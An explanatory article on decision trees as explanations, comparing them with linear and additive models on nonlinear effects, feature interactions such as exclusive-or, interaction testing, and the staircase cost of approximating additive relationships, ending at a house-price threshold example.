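# Decision trees as explanations: nonlinearity, feature interactions, instability and size

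## What is a decision tree, and how does it explain a prediction?

A decision tree is a model that predicts an outcome by sorting cases with a series of simple questions. A bank's tree might first check whether an applicant earns less than a certain amount, then whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and then predict whether the applicant will repay or default. A learning algorithm chooses the questions using records of past cases. Classification trees predict a category, such as repay or default, and regression trees predict a number, such as a price. Both are considered easy to explain, because an applicant who wants to know why they got a bad score can look up the questions and answers that produced it.

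James Morgan and John Sonquist introduced decision trees in 1963 to find interactions in survey data. An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature (an input such as age or income) depends on the value of another. *Decision Trees*, a short history by the software company Integrio, lists their procedure, Automatic Interaction Detection, among the first algorithms to produce classification trees.

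A split is the test at a node of the tree, usually whether one feature is below a threshold, and it sends each case left or right. The first split is the root. A leaf is an end point that covers one region of the possible inputs and gives one prediction. A path is the sequence of splits from the root to a leaf. The depth of a tree is the number of splits on its longest path, and its size is the number of leaves. The size can reach 2 to the power of the depth, so a tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves.

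A single formula covers every tree of this kind:

f(x) = Σₘ cₘ · 1{x ∈ Rₘ}

Here x is the list of feature values for one case, Rₘ is the region that belongs to leaf m, and cₘ is that leaf's constant. The indicator 1{x ∈ Rₘ} equals 1 if the case lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The regions don't overlap and together cover all inputs, so exactly one indicator equals 1 and the sum is that leaf's constant. In a regression tree, the constant is the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf. A classification tree usually predicts the most common class among the training cases in the leaf.

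### How the algorithm chooses the splits

CART, short for classification and regression trees, dates from a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues. Molnar, in *Decision trees*, calls it probably the most popular algorithm for growing a tree. It starts with all the training cases in one node. For each feature, it tries every threshold that would divide the cases differently and scores the two resulting groups. If the feature has categories, such as the season, it tries different groupings of them instead. It keeps the split with the best score across all features, then repeats the search inside each of the two groups.

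The score measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. For a numerical outcome CART uses the variance, where n is the number of cases in the group, yᵢ the outcome of case i and ȳ their average:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

For a classification it uses the Gini impurity, where pₖ is the share of cases that belong to class k:

G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

CART weights each group's impurity by its share of the cases, adds the two results, and chooses the split with the lowest total. Suppose a node holds five people who repaid a loan and five who defaulted. Its Gini impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest value possible with two classes. A split that puts four repayers and one defaulter on the left, and one repayer and four defaulters on the right, gives each side an impurity of 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, an improvement of 0.18. A perfect split would bring the total to zero, because a group with only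 one class has no impurity, as Palamara notes in *Statistical Machine Learning*.

Suppose a split sends a share w of the cases left, and the average outcomes on the two sides are a and b. The split then lowers the variance by w(1 − w)(a − b)². When variance is the splitting criterion, a good split therefore separates the averages widely without leaving one side almost empty.

The search stops when it meets a limit the analyst has set, such as a minimum number of cases in a leaf or a maximum depth. Analysts may also prune the tree afterwards by cutting back branches that add little. Computer scientists call this search greedy because it takes the best split at each node without looking ahead. Course notes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, point out that the first split is therefore the best single split but need not be the first split of the best tree. CART guarantees only that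 no other single split would have scored better at that point, so the question at the top may not be the most important fact about the data, although people who read the tree as an explanation may naturally take it that way.

### Reading a tree of bike rentals

Molnar's example is a regression tree for the number of bikes rented each day from Capital Bikeshare, a company in Washington, D.C. The features include the weather, the season and the day number, which counts days from the start of 2011 and so reflects the service's growing popularity. CART used only the day number and the temperature when the depth was capped at 2. Molnar gives the tree's four predictions as about 1,800, 3,900, 4,600 and 6,600 bikes.

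More exact figures come from LMU's *Rule-based Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Munich. The slides give the average at every node of a depth-3 tree whose top two levels have essentially the same splits as Molnar's. The two sources differ noticeably at one leaf, the one for cold days late in the period, where Molnar has 4,600 and LMU has 4,408. With LMU's figures, the depth-2 tree looks like this:

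| Path | Predicted rentals | Contribution of day number | Contribution of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day below 106 | 1,798 | −2,706 | 0 |
| Day 106 to 434 | 3,934 | −570 | 0 |
| Day 435 or later, below 12 °C | 4,408 | +1,603 | −1,699 |
| Day 435 or later, 12 °C or above | 6,634 | +1,603 | +527 |

The most direct way to explain a prediction is to recite the path, with "and" between the conditions: the day number is at least 435 and the temperature is at least 12 degrees, therefore the prediction is 6,634. Two conditions on the same feature merge into a range, as they do for the days from 106 to 434. Nothing in this explanation is approximate. A person who checks the conditions has carried out the model's whole calculation for that day. (The path may still contain conditions that the prediction did not need: Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*,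 showed that it can be arbitrarily longer than a minimal reason.)

The other leaves show what the tree would have predicted under different conditions. This is useful because people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. For a warm day late in the period, the prediction would have been 4,408 if the temperature had been below 12 degrees, and 3,934 if the same warm day had come in the middle stretch. Molnar counts this as a main strength of trees. In *Desiderata for Interpretability* (2019), Sokol and Flach built a method for explaining a tree's predictions with "what if" statements of this kind. These statements describe only how the model's prediction would change. The tree predicts 2,226 fewer rentals in Washington if the day is cold, but a model fitted to past records cannot settle whether cold weather would really have reduced rentals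 by that much on a given day.

The last two columns of the table come from a reading that turns the path into a sum. Before any split, the best guess for a day is the overall average, 4,504. Days from 435 onwards average 6,107, so the first split contributes +1,603. The warm days among them average 6,634, so the second contributes +527. In general,

prediction = overall average + Σ (average after the split − average before it),

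where the sum runs over the splits on the path. The averages in between cancel, which is why the total always comes out right: 4,504 + 1,603 + 527 = 6,634. If a feature appears in several splits, its contributions add up. For the earliest days the day number contributes −1,090 at the first split and −1,616 at the second, −2,706 in all.

A contribution measures the distance from the average case at a node, so it changes if the mix of cases there changes. In the late period, warmth adds 527 and cold subtracts 1,699. The amounts differ because about three-quarters of the late days were warm, which puts the average for the period closer to the figure for warm days.

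### The same day in a linear model

The usual rival to a tree, where people want a model they can read, is a linear model. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results:

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Logistic regression does the same and then turns the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An additive model replaces each product with a function of that one feature, f(x) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), and each function may be curved.

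In *Example*, a companion page, Molnar fits a linear model to the bike data. The weight for temperature is 110.7, so each extra degree raises the prediction by 110.7 bikes if all other features stay the same. Each day that passes adds 4.9 bikes. Rain, snow or storm lowers the prediction by 1,901.5 bikes compared with good weather. Each feature's weight gives its effect for every day in the data, which no single path in a tree does. The condition that all other features stay the same is a weakness, as Molnar admits, because features tend to change together. A house, for example, rarely gains rooms without gaining floor area. A feature's weight can also change depending on which other features the model includes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, where the sign of the association may depend on whether the model also includes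 old age, infancy and weak immunity.

The two kinds of explanation are easiest to compare on a single day. Molnar takes one in *Explain Individual Predictions*: a Thursday in January 2011, day number 5, with good weather and a temperature of 1.6 degrees. Multiplying its feature values by the rounded weights gives

2,399 (constant) + 125 (working day) + 178 (temperature) − 902 (humidity) − 255 (wind) + 25 (day number) = 1,570,

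against the 1,571 that Molnar reports from the unrounded model. The true count was 1,606. Molnar explains the low prediction by comparing these terms with their usual size: temperature and day number both add far less than on most days.

The tree puts the same day in its first leaf and predicts 1,798 bikes, using only the day number and not the temperature. The two models' predictions differ by about 230 bikes, and their explanations for the low figure also differ, though each is accurate for its own model. The first 105 days ran from January to mid-April, when the service was new and the weather was mostly cold, so a split on the day number captures some of both effects. Someone who used that leaf to find out whether cold keeps cyclists at home would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

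The two models also treat temperature differently. In the linear model, a temperature of 20 degrees adds 2,214 bikes on any day of any year. In the depth-2 tree, temperature matters only from day 435 onwards, which is an interaction. It would be rash to read much into this interaction, because LMU's depth-3 tree also splits the middle period by temperature, at 14 degrees, an effect that the cap on depth had hidden. Statlect's *Decision tree* describes a tree as a linear regression on indicator variables. In this view, the tree adds up constants for membership of regions, whereas the linear model adds up multiples of the features themselves. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's book, remarks that a sum of many single-split trees is roughly an additive model again, since each tree uses only one feature.

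The tree that uses the day number comes from earlier editions of Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The third edition (2025) replaces the day number with the count of rentals two days before, as described in its chapter *Data and Models*. On this version of the data, linear regression predicted bike rentals more accurately than the tree. Its typical error on unseen days (the root mean squared error) was 948 bikes, compared with 1,056 for the tree.

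### One prediction or the whole model

A path explains one prediction, but explaining how the model behaves for all inputs requires every leaf. The difference hardly matters when a tree has four leaves. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, although a single prediction takes at most ten questions.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, work through every step to the output. Lipton notes that a tree's total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of a path, so a deep tree can be easy to simulate for one case but impossible to take in as a whole. Lipton concludes that neither trees nor linear models are interpretable by nature, since a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough features could be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as reasonable time is a matter of judgement, and researchers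 often settle it by choosing a limit themselves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, limits the maximum depth of its standard trees to make them simulatable. Whether people can follow the resulting trees has to be tested separately.

One way to summarize a whole tree is to add up, for each feature, the reduction in variance or impurity from every split that uses it, and then scale the totals to sum to 100. The first split of the bike tree puts about 60 percent of days on one side, so by the formula above it lowers the variance by 0.6 × 0.4 × (6,107 − 3,414)², or about 1.74 million. The temperature split applies to only two-fifths of days and, weighted for that, lowers the variance by less than 0.4 million. In LMU's depth-3 tree, the day number scores about 80, temperature 18 and humidity 3. This ranking is compact, but it doesn't show the direction of each effect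 or the cases to which it applies.

### When the tree stands in for another model

Analysts also use trees to explain other models that people cannot read. Suppose a company forecasts rentals with a neural network. An analyst can run the network on data from many days, record its outputs, and grow a tree to predict those outputs instead of the true counts. This tree is called a surrogate tree. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's or, for categorical outputs, how often the two agree.

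"Day 435 or later and at least 12 degrees, therefore 6,634" fully describes the calculation when the tree made the forecast. When the network made it and the tree is only a surrogate, the sentence describes a calculation the network never performed, and it is informative only so far as the two models agree. A surrogate with high average fidelity may match the network on 95 days in 100 but fail on the five unusual days that prompted someone to ask for an explanation. Even where the outputs match, the network may have based its forecast on humidity or wind, which the tree never used.

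## When do nonlinear effects and interactions favour a tree over a linear model?

Linear regression predicted the bike rentals better than a tree did, but Molnar says that linear and logistic regression fail when the outcome has a nonlinear relationship with a feature or when features interact. This covers three patterns: thresholds, changes of direction and interactions. Of these, only interactions give a tree an advantage over models that treat each feature separately.

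### Thresholds and changes of direction

A threshold effect is a jump in the outcome at a particular value of a feature. Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when x is above it. The straight line with the smallest squared error is −0.25 + 1.5x. It predicts values below 0 at the low end of x and above 1 at the high end, and near the jump it predicts about 0.5, though every outcome there is 0 or 1. A tree with one split at 0.5 predicts every outcome correctly.

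An effect is non-monotone if it changes direction, as when very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous. Let the outcome be 1 for x below 0.25 or above 0.75, and 0 in between. The best line is flat, at 0.5. Someone reading the linear model would see a weight of zero and conclude that x has no effect, although x determines the outcome completely. A tree needs two splits and three leaves. Greedy learning finds them because a first split at 0.25 separates cases with an average outcome of 1 from cases with an average of 1/3.

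A linear model fitted to a nonlinear relationship may also give weight to features that don't matter. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test on mortality data in which the prediction should have depended only on age and body mass index. As the researchers made the true relationship less linear, a logistic regression lost accuracy and began to use irrelevant features. The test compared it with a boosted ensemble, a sum of many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Nobody can read such an ensemble as a single tree, so the test is better evidence against a badly fitting linear model than for a short tree.

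Thresholds and changes of direction favour a tree only over a model that fits a straight line to each feature. An additive model can fit curves that jump or turn, and so can a linear model with an added indicator for x above 0.5 or the square of x. The case for a tree is weaker still in classification, because a logistic regression on one feature also switches its predicted class at a single value. Consistent with this, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that logistic regression rose in the rankings and ordinary trees fell on classification datasets where one feature separated the classes especially well.

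### Two drugs that are dangerous together

Suppose that two drugs each leave the risk of some harm at 0.1, the same as for people who take neither, but that taking both raises it to 0.6. Let a equal 1 for people on drug A and 0 for everyone else, define b in the same way for drug B, and let the four combinations be equally common. The best linear fit is

risk = −0.025 + 0.25a + 0.25b

| Drugs taken | True risk | Linear model | Logistic regression | Three-leaf tree |
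|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The linear model's prediction is wrong by 0.125 for everyone, and it is negative for people who take neither drug. Logistic regression keeps its predictions between 0 and 1, but its predicted risk for people who take neither drug is still about a third of the true risk.

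The size of the linear model's error follows from one number. Drug A adds nothing without B and 0.5 with B, and the difference between those two effects measures the interaction:

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5

When the four cases are equally common, the best sum of separate effects misses each of them by I/4. The weight of 0.25 for drug A is the average of its effect without drug B, 0, and its effect with drug B, 0.5, so it isn't the correct effect for anyone. The weight also depends on who is in the data. If only one person in ten took drug B, independently of drug A, the weight for A would fall to 0.05, even though the drugs' effects had not changed.

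The tree splits on drug A and then, among people who take it, on drug B. Greedy learning finds this tree because each drug raises the average risk from 0.1 to 0.35, so a first split on either one reduces the variance. The predictions are right, but the drugs get unequal credit even though they affect the risk identically. Which drug ends up at the root is a matter of chance. If it is drug A, the method that expressed a path in the bike tree as a sum credits 0.125 to drug A and 0.25 to drug B for a person who takes both. Drug B also gets two-thirds of the tree's total importance.

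### The cost of adding a product

The linear modeller has a good reply, which is to add the product ab. It equals 1 for people on both drugs and 0 for everyone else, and the model

risk = 0.1 + 0a + 0b + 0.5ab

is exact too. It also treats the drugs alike, which the tree does not. So linear models can express interactions perfectly well, provided that somebody supplies the right product.

With 30 features there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible pairs and 4,060 triples. An analyst who tests every pair at the usual 5 percent level should expect about 22 to look significant even if no interactions exist. Interactions can also take forms other than a product. If temperature starts to matter only after a certain date, multiplying temperature by date will not describe the change well. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) makes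 this objection to older statistical methods, which often allow only products. The algorithm that grows a tree searches for the features and the cut-offs together.

With domain knowledge, a linear model can capture an interaction with very few extra terms. A pharmacologist who knows that one drug slows the breakdown of another can add just the product term for that pair. Without such knowledge, an analyst can add squares and products of all the features, then use the lasso, a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, to remove many of them. In the regression half of the benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, this approach ranked above both plain linear models and single trees, but its formulas were much longer than those of a plain linear model. Like trees, it also performed less well when the test cases came from a part of the outcome's range that was missing from the training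 data.

### Additive models with selected pairs

The explainable boosting machine automates the search for pairs. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, define it as an additive model with some two-feature terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome. For a numerical outcome, g usually leaves it unchanged, and for classification, g converts a probability to log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds its terms. A reader can view each one-feature term as a curve and each two-feature term as a heat map.

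*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method for choosing pairs. The method first fits the separate curves and computes the residuals, the part of the outcome that the curves leave unexplained. For each pair of features, it then places one cut on each feature and predicts the average residual in each of the four resulting quadrants. It tries every combination of cuts and ranks the pairs by how much squared error the best combination removes. The software keeps the top ten pairs by default, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). It then models each pair with small trees that split on one feature at the root and on the other below it (*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, 2023).

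For the two drugs, the additive fit leaves a residual of +0.125 for people on neither drug or both, and −0.125 for people on exactly one. Four quadrants capture this pattern completely, so the pair would rank at the top.

Recent comparisons favour explainable boosting machines over single trees, at least for numerical outcomes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, these machines ranked first across 137 regression datasets, while trees of depth 6 or less fell into the lowest group along with linear models. Linear models did poorly on the least linear datasets, and trees did poorly on the most linear ones. On 79 classification datasets, the boosting machines had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods had no stable order. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that there is no strict trade-off between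 accuracy and interpretability on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Choosing a short tree will therefore often reduce accuracy in regression. In classification the loss may be very small, but fitting both a short tree and a boosting machine is the only way to find out.

Accuracy is only part of the comparison, because these models take longer to read. With 30 features and ten pairs, a person has to consult 40 graphs and add up 40 values, which is a different kind of task from following three splits in a tree. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines had the best average rank of six models on 40 datasets, but they averaged 2,278 components on the real-world data, compared with between 94 and 140 for the rule-based models.

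The graphs can mislead as well. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns that adding an interaction between two features can change the apparent effect of each. In the two-drug example, drug A has no effect of its own in the formula 0.1 + 0.5ab. The formula −0.025 + 0.25a + 0.25b gives the same predictions if we add 0.125 for people on neither drug or both and subtract 0.125 for people on only one, but in this version drug A appears to add 0.25. The data fit both versions equally well, so the analyst has to choose a convention.

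The pairs may also make no sense to an expert, so *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes that analysts train the full model first and then let experts remove or add terms, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Exclusive-or, an interaction that greedy learning can miss

The usual way of growing a tree can miss an interaction entirely, although trees have a reputation for handling interactions. For example, two other drugs might each cancel the other's side effect, so that only people who take exactly one of them come to harm. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or.

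If the four combinations are again equally common, half the people on drug A come to harm, and so do half the people not on it. A split on A leaves an average of 0.5 on both sides, so its gain is zero, and the same is true of B. A four-leaf tree that splits on A at the root and then on B on both sides would still be exact. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) points out that CART fails to recover exclusive-or even though it is itself a depth-2 tree.

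In *Breiman meets Bellman*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) prove a version of this for continuous features. Every possible first split has the same score, so the root is effectively random. Irrelevant features make this worse, because in a real sample noise gives every feature a small nonzero gain, and the tree splits on whichever feature has the largest. With 30 yes-or-no features, only two of which matter, the chance that the root uses one of those two is about 1 in 15. An analyst who requires a minimum gain before each split may get a tree with no splits, and could easily conclude that nothing in the data predicts the outcome.

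Once the tree has split on drug A by luck, drug B has a large gain and greedy learning picks it next. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since neither feature is detectable until the tree has split on the other. They also work out which interactions greedy trees can learn when features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of their products. Leaving aside cases where the coefficients happen to cancel, greedy learning succeeds if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature.

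The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ passes this test because x₃ is the only new feature in the last term. Exclusive-or fails because its only term, x₁x₂, introduces two new features at once. The first pair of drugs passes because their risk in this coding is 0.225 + 0.125x₁ + 0.125x₂ + 0.125x₁x₂. When a function passes and depends on only a few features, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of features, but it grows exponentially when the function fails.

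It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. Exact exclusive-or depends on a balance that real data rarely have. If seven people in ten took drug B, 30 percent of people on A would come to harm, against 70 percent of people not on A, and greedy learning would have a clear difference to split on. Near-balance is still a problem, because greedy learning then has only a weak effect to start from. Tan and colleagues show that the minimum number of cases rises with the inverse square of that effect, so an effect half as large needs about four times the data.

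*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that looking two splits ahead solves the two-feature case, and more thorough searches go further. A linear model that includes the product of the two features also fits this case exactly, as a + b − 2ab. The quadrant search of Lou and colleagues would find the pair too, because it always considers two features together. In this case, an additive model with selected pairs detects an interaction that an ordinary tree may miss.

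### Testing whether an interaction is real

A path that uses two features does not show that they interact. Suppose that the baseline risk is 0.1, drug A always adds 0.1 and drug B always adds 0.2. The tree needs four leaves, with risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the path "A and B, therefore 0.4" looks just like a path from a tree with an interaction. To tell the difference, one has to compare the effect of B on the two sides of the split on A, which here is 0.2 on both. If a depth limit or too few cases had left B on one side only, the tree would display an interaction that does not exist. Correlated features can cause a similar problem, and *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) cautions that a rule with several features may reflect only their separate effects.

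For two yes-or-no features, the simplest test is to estimate I and its standard error. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the standard error for the first pair of drugs is

√[(3 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 100] ≈ 0.07,

so an interaction of 0.5 is about seven standard errors from zero. With ten people in each group it is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. That would be fair evidence if a pharmacologist had named the pair in advance. It would be poor evidence if the pair was the best of 435, since about a dozen pairs would do as well by chance.

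With many features, one can test for an interaction by comparing two models on data that neither has seen. Sorokina and colleagues say that xᵢ and xⱼ do not interact if the function can be written as a sum of two parts, one without xᵢ and one without xⱼ. They train one model without restrictions and another that must have this form. They count the interaction as real if the unrestricted model predicts better by more than three standard deviations of its own performance across repeated runs. In data on bird numbers, they found a strong interaction between time and place, which they attribute to an eye disease that was spreading from the northeastern United States.

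This test does not work with a single tree. Banning features A and B from the same path prevents them from interacting, but a tree with A at its root can then never use B, so its accuracy drops even when the two effects simply add up. Sorokina and colleagues therefore use sums of trees, in which A and B can appear in different trees. Correlated features can still cause errors. If a third feature is nearly a copy of B, the restricted model can use it instead, and the test misses the interaction. Lou and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a feature that resembles one member of a truly interacting pair is selected in that member's place.

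The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced, measures interactions inside a model that is already trained. It relies on partial dependence, the model's average prediction when one or two features are fixed and the others vary as they do in the data. With F for partial dependence, shifted to average zero, and sums over all cases,

H² = Σ (F_ab − F_a − F_b)² / Σ F_ab²

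For the first pair of drugs H² is 1/3, and for exclusive-or it is 1. The statistic is easy to compare across pairs, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that there are no agreed thresholds for a strong interaction and that H can exceed 1. In a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H missed the true interaction and was highest for pairs of features that had no effect on the outcome. This is probably because of the division. When two features have almost no effect, the denominator is tiny and noise can make the ratio large. A sensible safeguard, which the *pre* package offers, is to compute the statistic again for models trained on artificial data without interactions and see how large it gets. For random forests, which average many trees, *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (2014)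 provides a significance test.

Deeper trees can predict better even when features don't interact, though analysts sometimes treat the improvement as evidence of an interaction. A single tree with one split can use only one feature, so more splits will help with almost any relationship. The inference is more plausible for boosted ensembles, because a sum of one-split trees is additive and only deeper trees can express interactions. However, *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* gives several counterexamples. In one, the outcome is the number of heads in ten coin flips plus noise, which is purely additive. With 100 trees and a slow learning rate, trees of depth 3 still had a lower average error than trees of depth 1 (1.89 against 1.97), because the shallow model had not learned enough. With the learning rate tuned for each depth, depth 1 had the lower error (0.79 against 0.82).

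Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale of the outcome. In another of the essay's examples, small red gemstones cost $100, small blue ones $200, big red ones $300 and big blue ones $600. Blue adds $100 to the price of a small stone and $300 to the price of a big one, so there is an interaction in dollars. But blue always doubles the price and big size always triples it, so there is no interaction in a model that multiplies effects. Other interactions remain on any scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. Neither drug in the first pair changes the risk on its own, so both separate effects are zero on any such scale, and no sum or product of them can reach 0.6.

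### When a short tree is the clearer description

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *(Decision, Classification, Regression, Prediction) Trees in Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), calls trees extremely useful and highly interpretable, but says he cannot think of a system for which a tree is plausibly the correct model. If he is right, a short tree has to be justified as a good summary, and whether it is one depends more on the shape of the relationship than on whether interactions are present.

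The case for a tree over a linear model is strongest when an effect appears only within a group, as when a drug harms only people who already take another. It also helps if the outcome jumps at a few cut-offs, and if at least one of the features involved has a visible effect by itself, since greedy learning may otherwise never find the group. A tree is less suitable when many other features have separate effects, because it would have to repeat their splits across many branches.

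Trees gain most when the group has more than two conditions. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin et al., 2021) observes that additive models usually include only a few interactions, all pairwise, whereas trees can handle complex interactions among categories. Suppose the first pair of drugs is dangerous only for people with kidney disease, and that all eight combinations are equally common. The best additive model with every pairwise interaction is then wrong by about 0.06 for everyone. A tree needs four leaves, and its one high-risk path is a rule that a doctor could apply directly: if a patient takes drugs A and B and has kidney disease, the risk is 0.6.

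## What does a tree make complicated that a linear model states simply?

When the outcome rises steadily with x, a linear model can describe the relationship with one weight. A tree predicts a constant in each leaf, so it has to approximate the rise with a series of steps. This makes the steady rise harder for a tree to describe than an interaction such as two drugs that are harmful only in combination, which takes only three leaves.

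### The staircase

Suppose that y = x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no noise. A tree with L leaves of equal width predicts the midpoint of each leaf. It is exactly right in the middle of a leaf and furthest off at the edges:

largest error = 1/(2L)

mean squared error = 1/(12L²)

With eight leaves, no prediction is off by more than 0.0625. The variance of y is 1/12, and a tree with L leaves fails to explain 1/L² of it, which is a quarter with two leaves and less than 2 percent with eight. A short tree is therefore a tolerable summary of a straight line in a single feature, although bringing every prediction within 0.01 would take 50 leaves.

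A tree needs many more leaves when several features add up. Let y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. To keep eight steps in every feature, the tree needs a leaf for each combination of steps, or 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 leaves, while the linear model needs three weights, all equal to 1. With s features and L steps in each, the tree needs Lˢ leaves.

Each path in the 512-leaf tree still has only nine questions, but the tree loses the general statement that one more unit of x₁ always adds one unit to y. It contains the staircase for x₁ 64 times, once for each combination of steps in x₂ and x₃, and a reader would have to compare them all to see that they are the same.

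Arranging the splits more cleverly would not help. When the outcome is the sum of s features of this kind, any tree with M leaves fails to explain at least a fraction M^(−2/s) of the variance, because the best shape for a leaf is a cube and the best way to divide the space is into equal cubes. With three features, a tree with eight leaves leaves at least a quarter of the variance unexplained. With ten features, matching that takes 1,024 leaves. A tree of depth 3 can test only three of the ten features for any one case, so it leaves more than three-quarters unexplained.

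Classification has the same problem when the boundary between the classes is diagonal. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, another set of LMU slides, shows an example with two features and notes that logistic regression would need fewer parameters. Suppose a case belongs to class 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1. A tree that cuts x₁ into four strips and then splits each strip once on x₂ has eight leaves and still misclassifies about 6 percent of cases. Logistic regression can draw the boundary exactly with two weights and a constant.

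Trees also extrapolate poorly, according to the slides. A tree with eight leaves, trained on y = x between 0 and 1, predicts 0.94 for x = 3. The linear model predicts 3, which is correct only if y = x still holds there.

### What the steps cost in data

A large tree is hard to read, and it also needs a great deal of data, because each leaf has to estimate its own constant. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, worked out how much. They assume that the outcome is a sum of smooth functions, one for each of s features, plus noise with variance σ². There may be many other features that have no effect. For a tree with M leaves and n training cases, they prove that the expected squared error is at least

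Σ (share of cases in leaf) × (variance of the true function in leaf) + Mσ²/(2n)

The sum over leaves is the bias, the error that would remain even with unlimited data because each leaf predicts a single value while the true function slopes. The last term is the variance, which comes from averaging a limited number of noisy cases and grows in proportion to the number of leaves. The paper also gives an upper bound of the same form, with larger constants and a small extra term for leaves that receive no cases.

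In the staircase example, the bias cannot fall below (s/12)M^(−2/s). Adding leaves lowers this figure but raises the variance, and the best compromise lets M grow in proportion to n^(s/(s+2)). The error then falls in proportion to

n^(−2/(s+2))

Tan, Agarwal and Yu prove that no tree in their class can beat this rate. Their theorem covers curved functions and correlated features, provided that each of the s functions has a stretch on which its slope stays away from zero. (Yes-or-no features need a separate bound, because a finite tree can fit them exactly.)

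Methods designed for additive data can have error that falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), however many features matter, unless the number of irrelevant features is enormous. At that rate, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data. A tree also needs 2.8 times as much when only one feature matters, but it needs 64 times as much when ten matter and 2,048 times as much when twenty do.

The size of the error matters as well as the rate. Suppose again that the target is the sum of three features, with 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 0.01. If the variance term is about Mσ²/n, the best tree has roughly 340 leaves and an expected squared error of about 0.0085, compared with 0.00004 for linear regression. The tree's error is about 200 times larger, but it is only about 3 percent of the variance that the features produce. The tree's predictions would therefore be good enough for many purposes,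 although its 340 leaves would be useless as an explanation.

The bound holds even if someone who knew the true function chose the splits, so greedy learning can't be the cause. Tan, Agarwal and Yu attribute the problem to averaging only within leaves. In additive data, the effect of x₁ is the same whatever the other features are, so every case carries information about it. Linear regression uses all the cases to estimate one weight for x₁, whereas a tree bases each prediction only on the cases in one leaf.

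The theorem applies to "honest" trees, which use one sample to choose the splits and a separate one to compute the averages. CART normally uses the same cases for both. To see whether this matters, the three researchers ran simulations with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 had an effect. Honest CART trees came close to the theoretical rates. Ordinary CART trees improved at a similar rate but had larger errors, which may be partly because the honest trees had a second sample of equal size. Random forests improved much faster than single trees, but still more slowly than the best possible rate for additive data.

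The assumption of smoothness matters more in practice. If the true function is a step function with few steps, a tree with the right splits has no bias and the bound does not apply. The bound also shrinks when a few features account for most of the effect, so a tree does worst when many features each contribute a little, as they might in a credit score or a measure of general health.

### Jumps at the thresholds

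Because of the steps, a small change in an input can also leave a tree's prediction the same or make it jump. Molnar imagines a house-price calculator based on a tree with a split at 100.5 square metres. The owners enter 99 square metres and get a price of €200,000. Then they remember a 2-square-metre storage room with a sloping wall and aren't sure how much of it counts. At 100 square metres the price is still €200,000, but at 101 it is €205,000.

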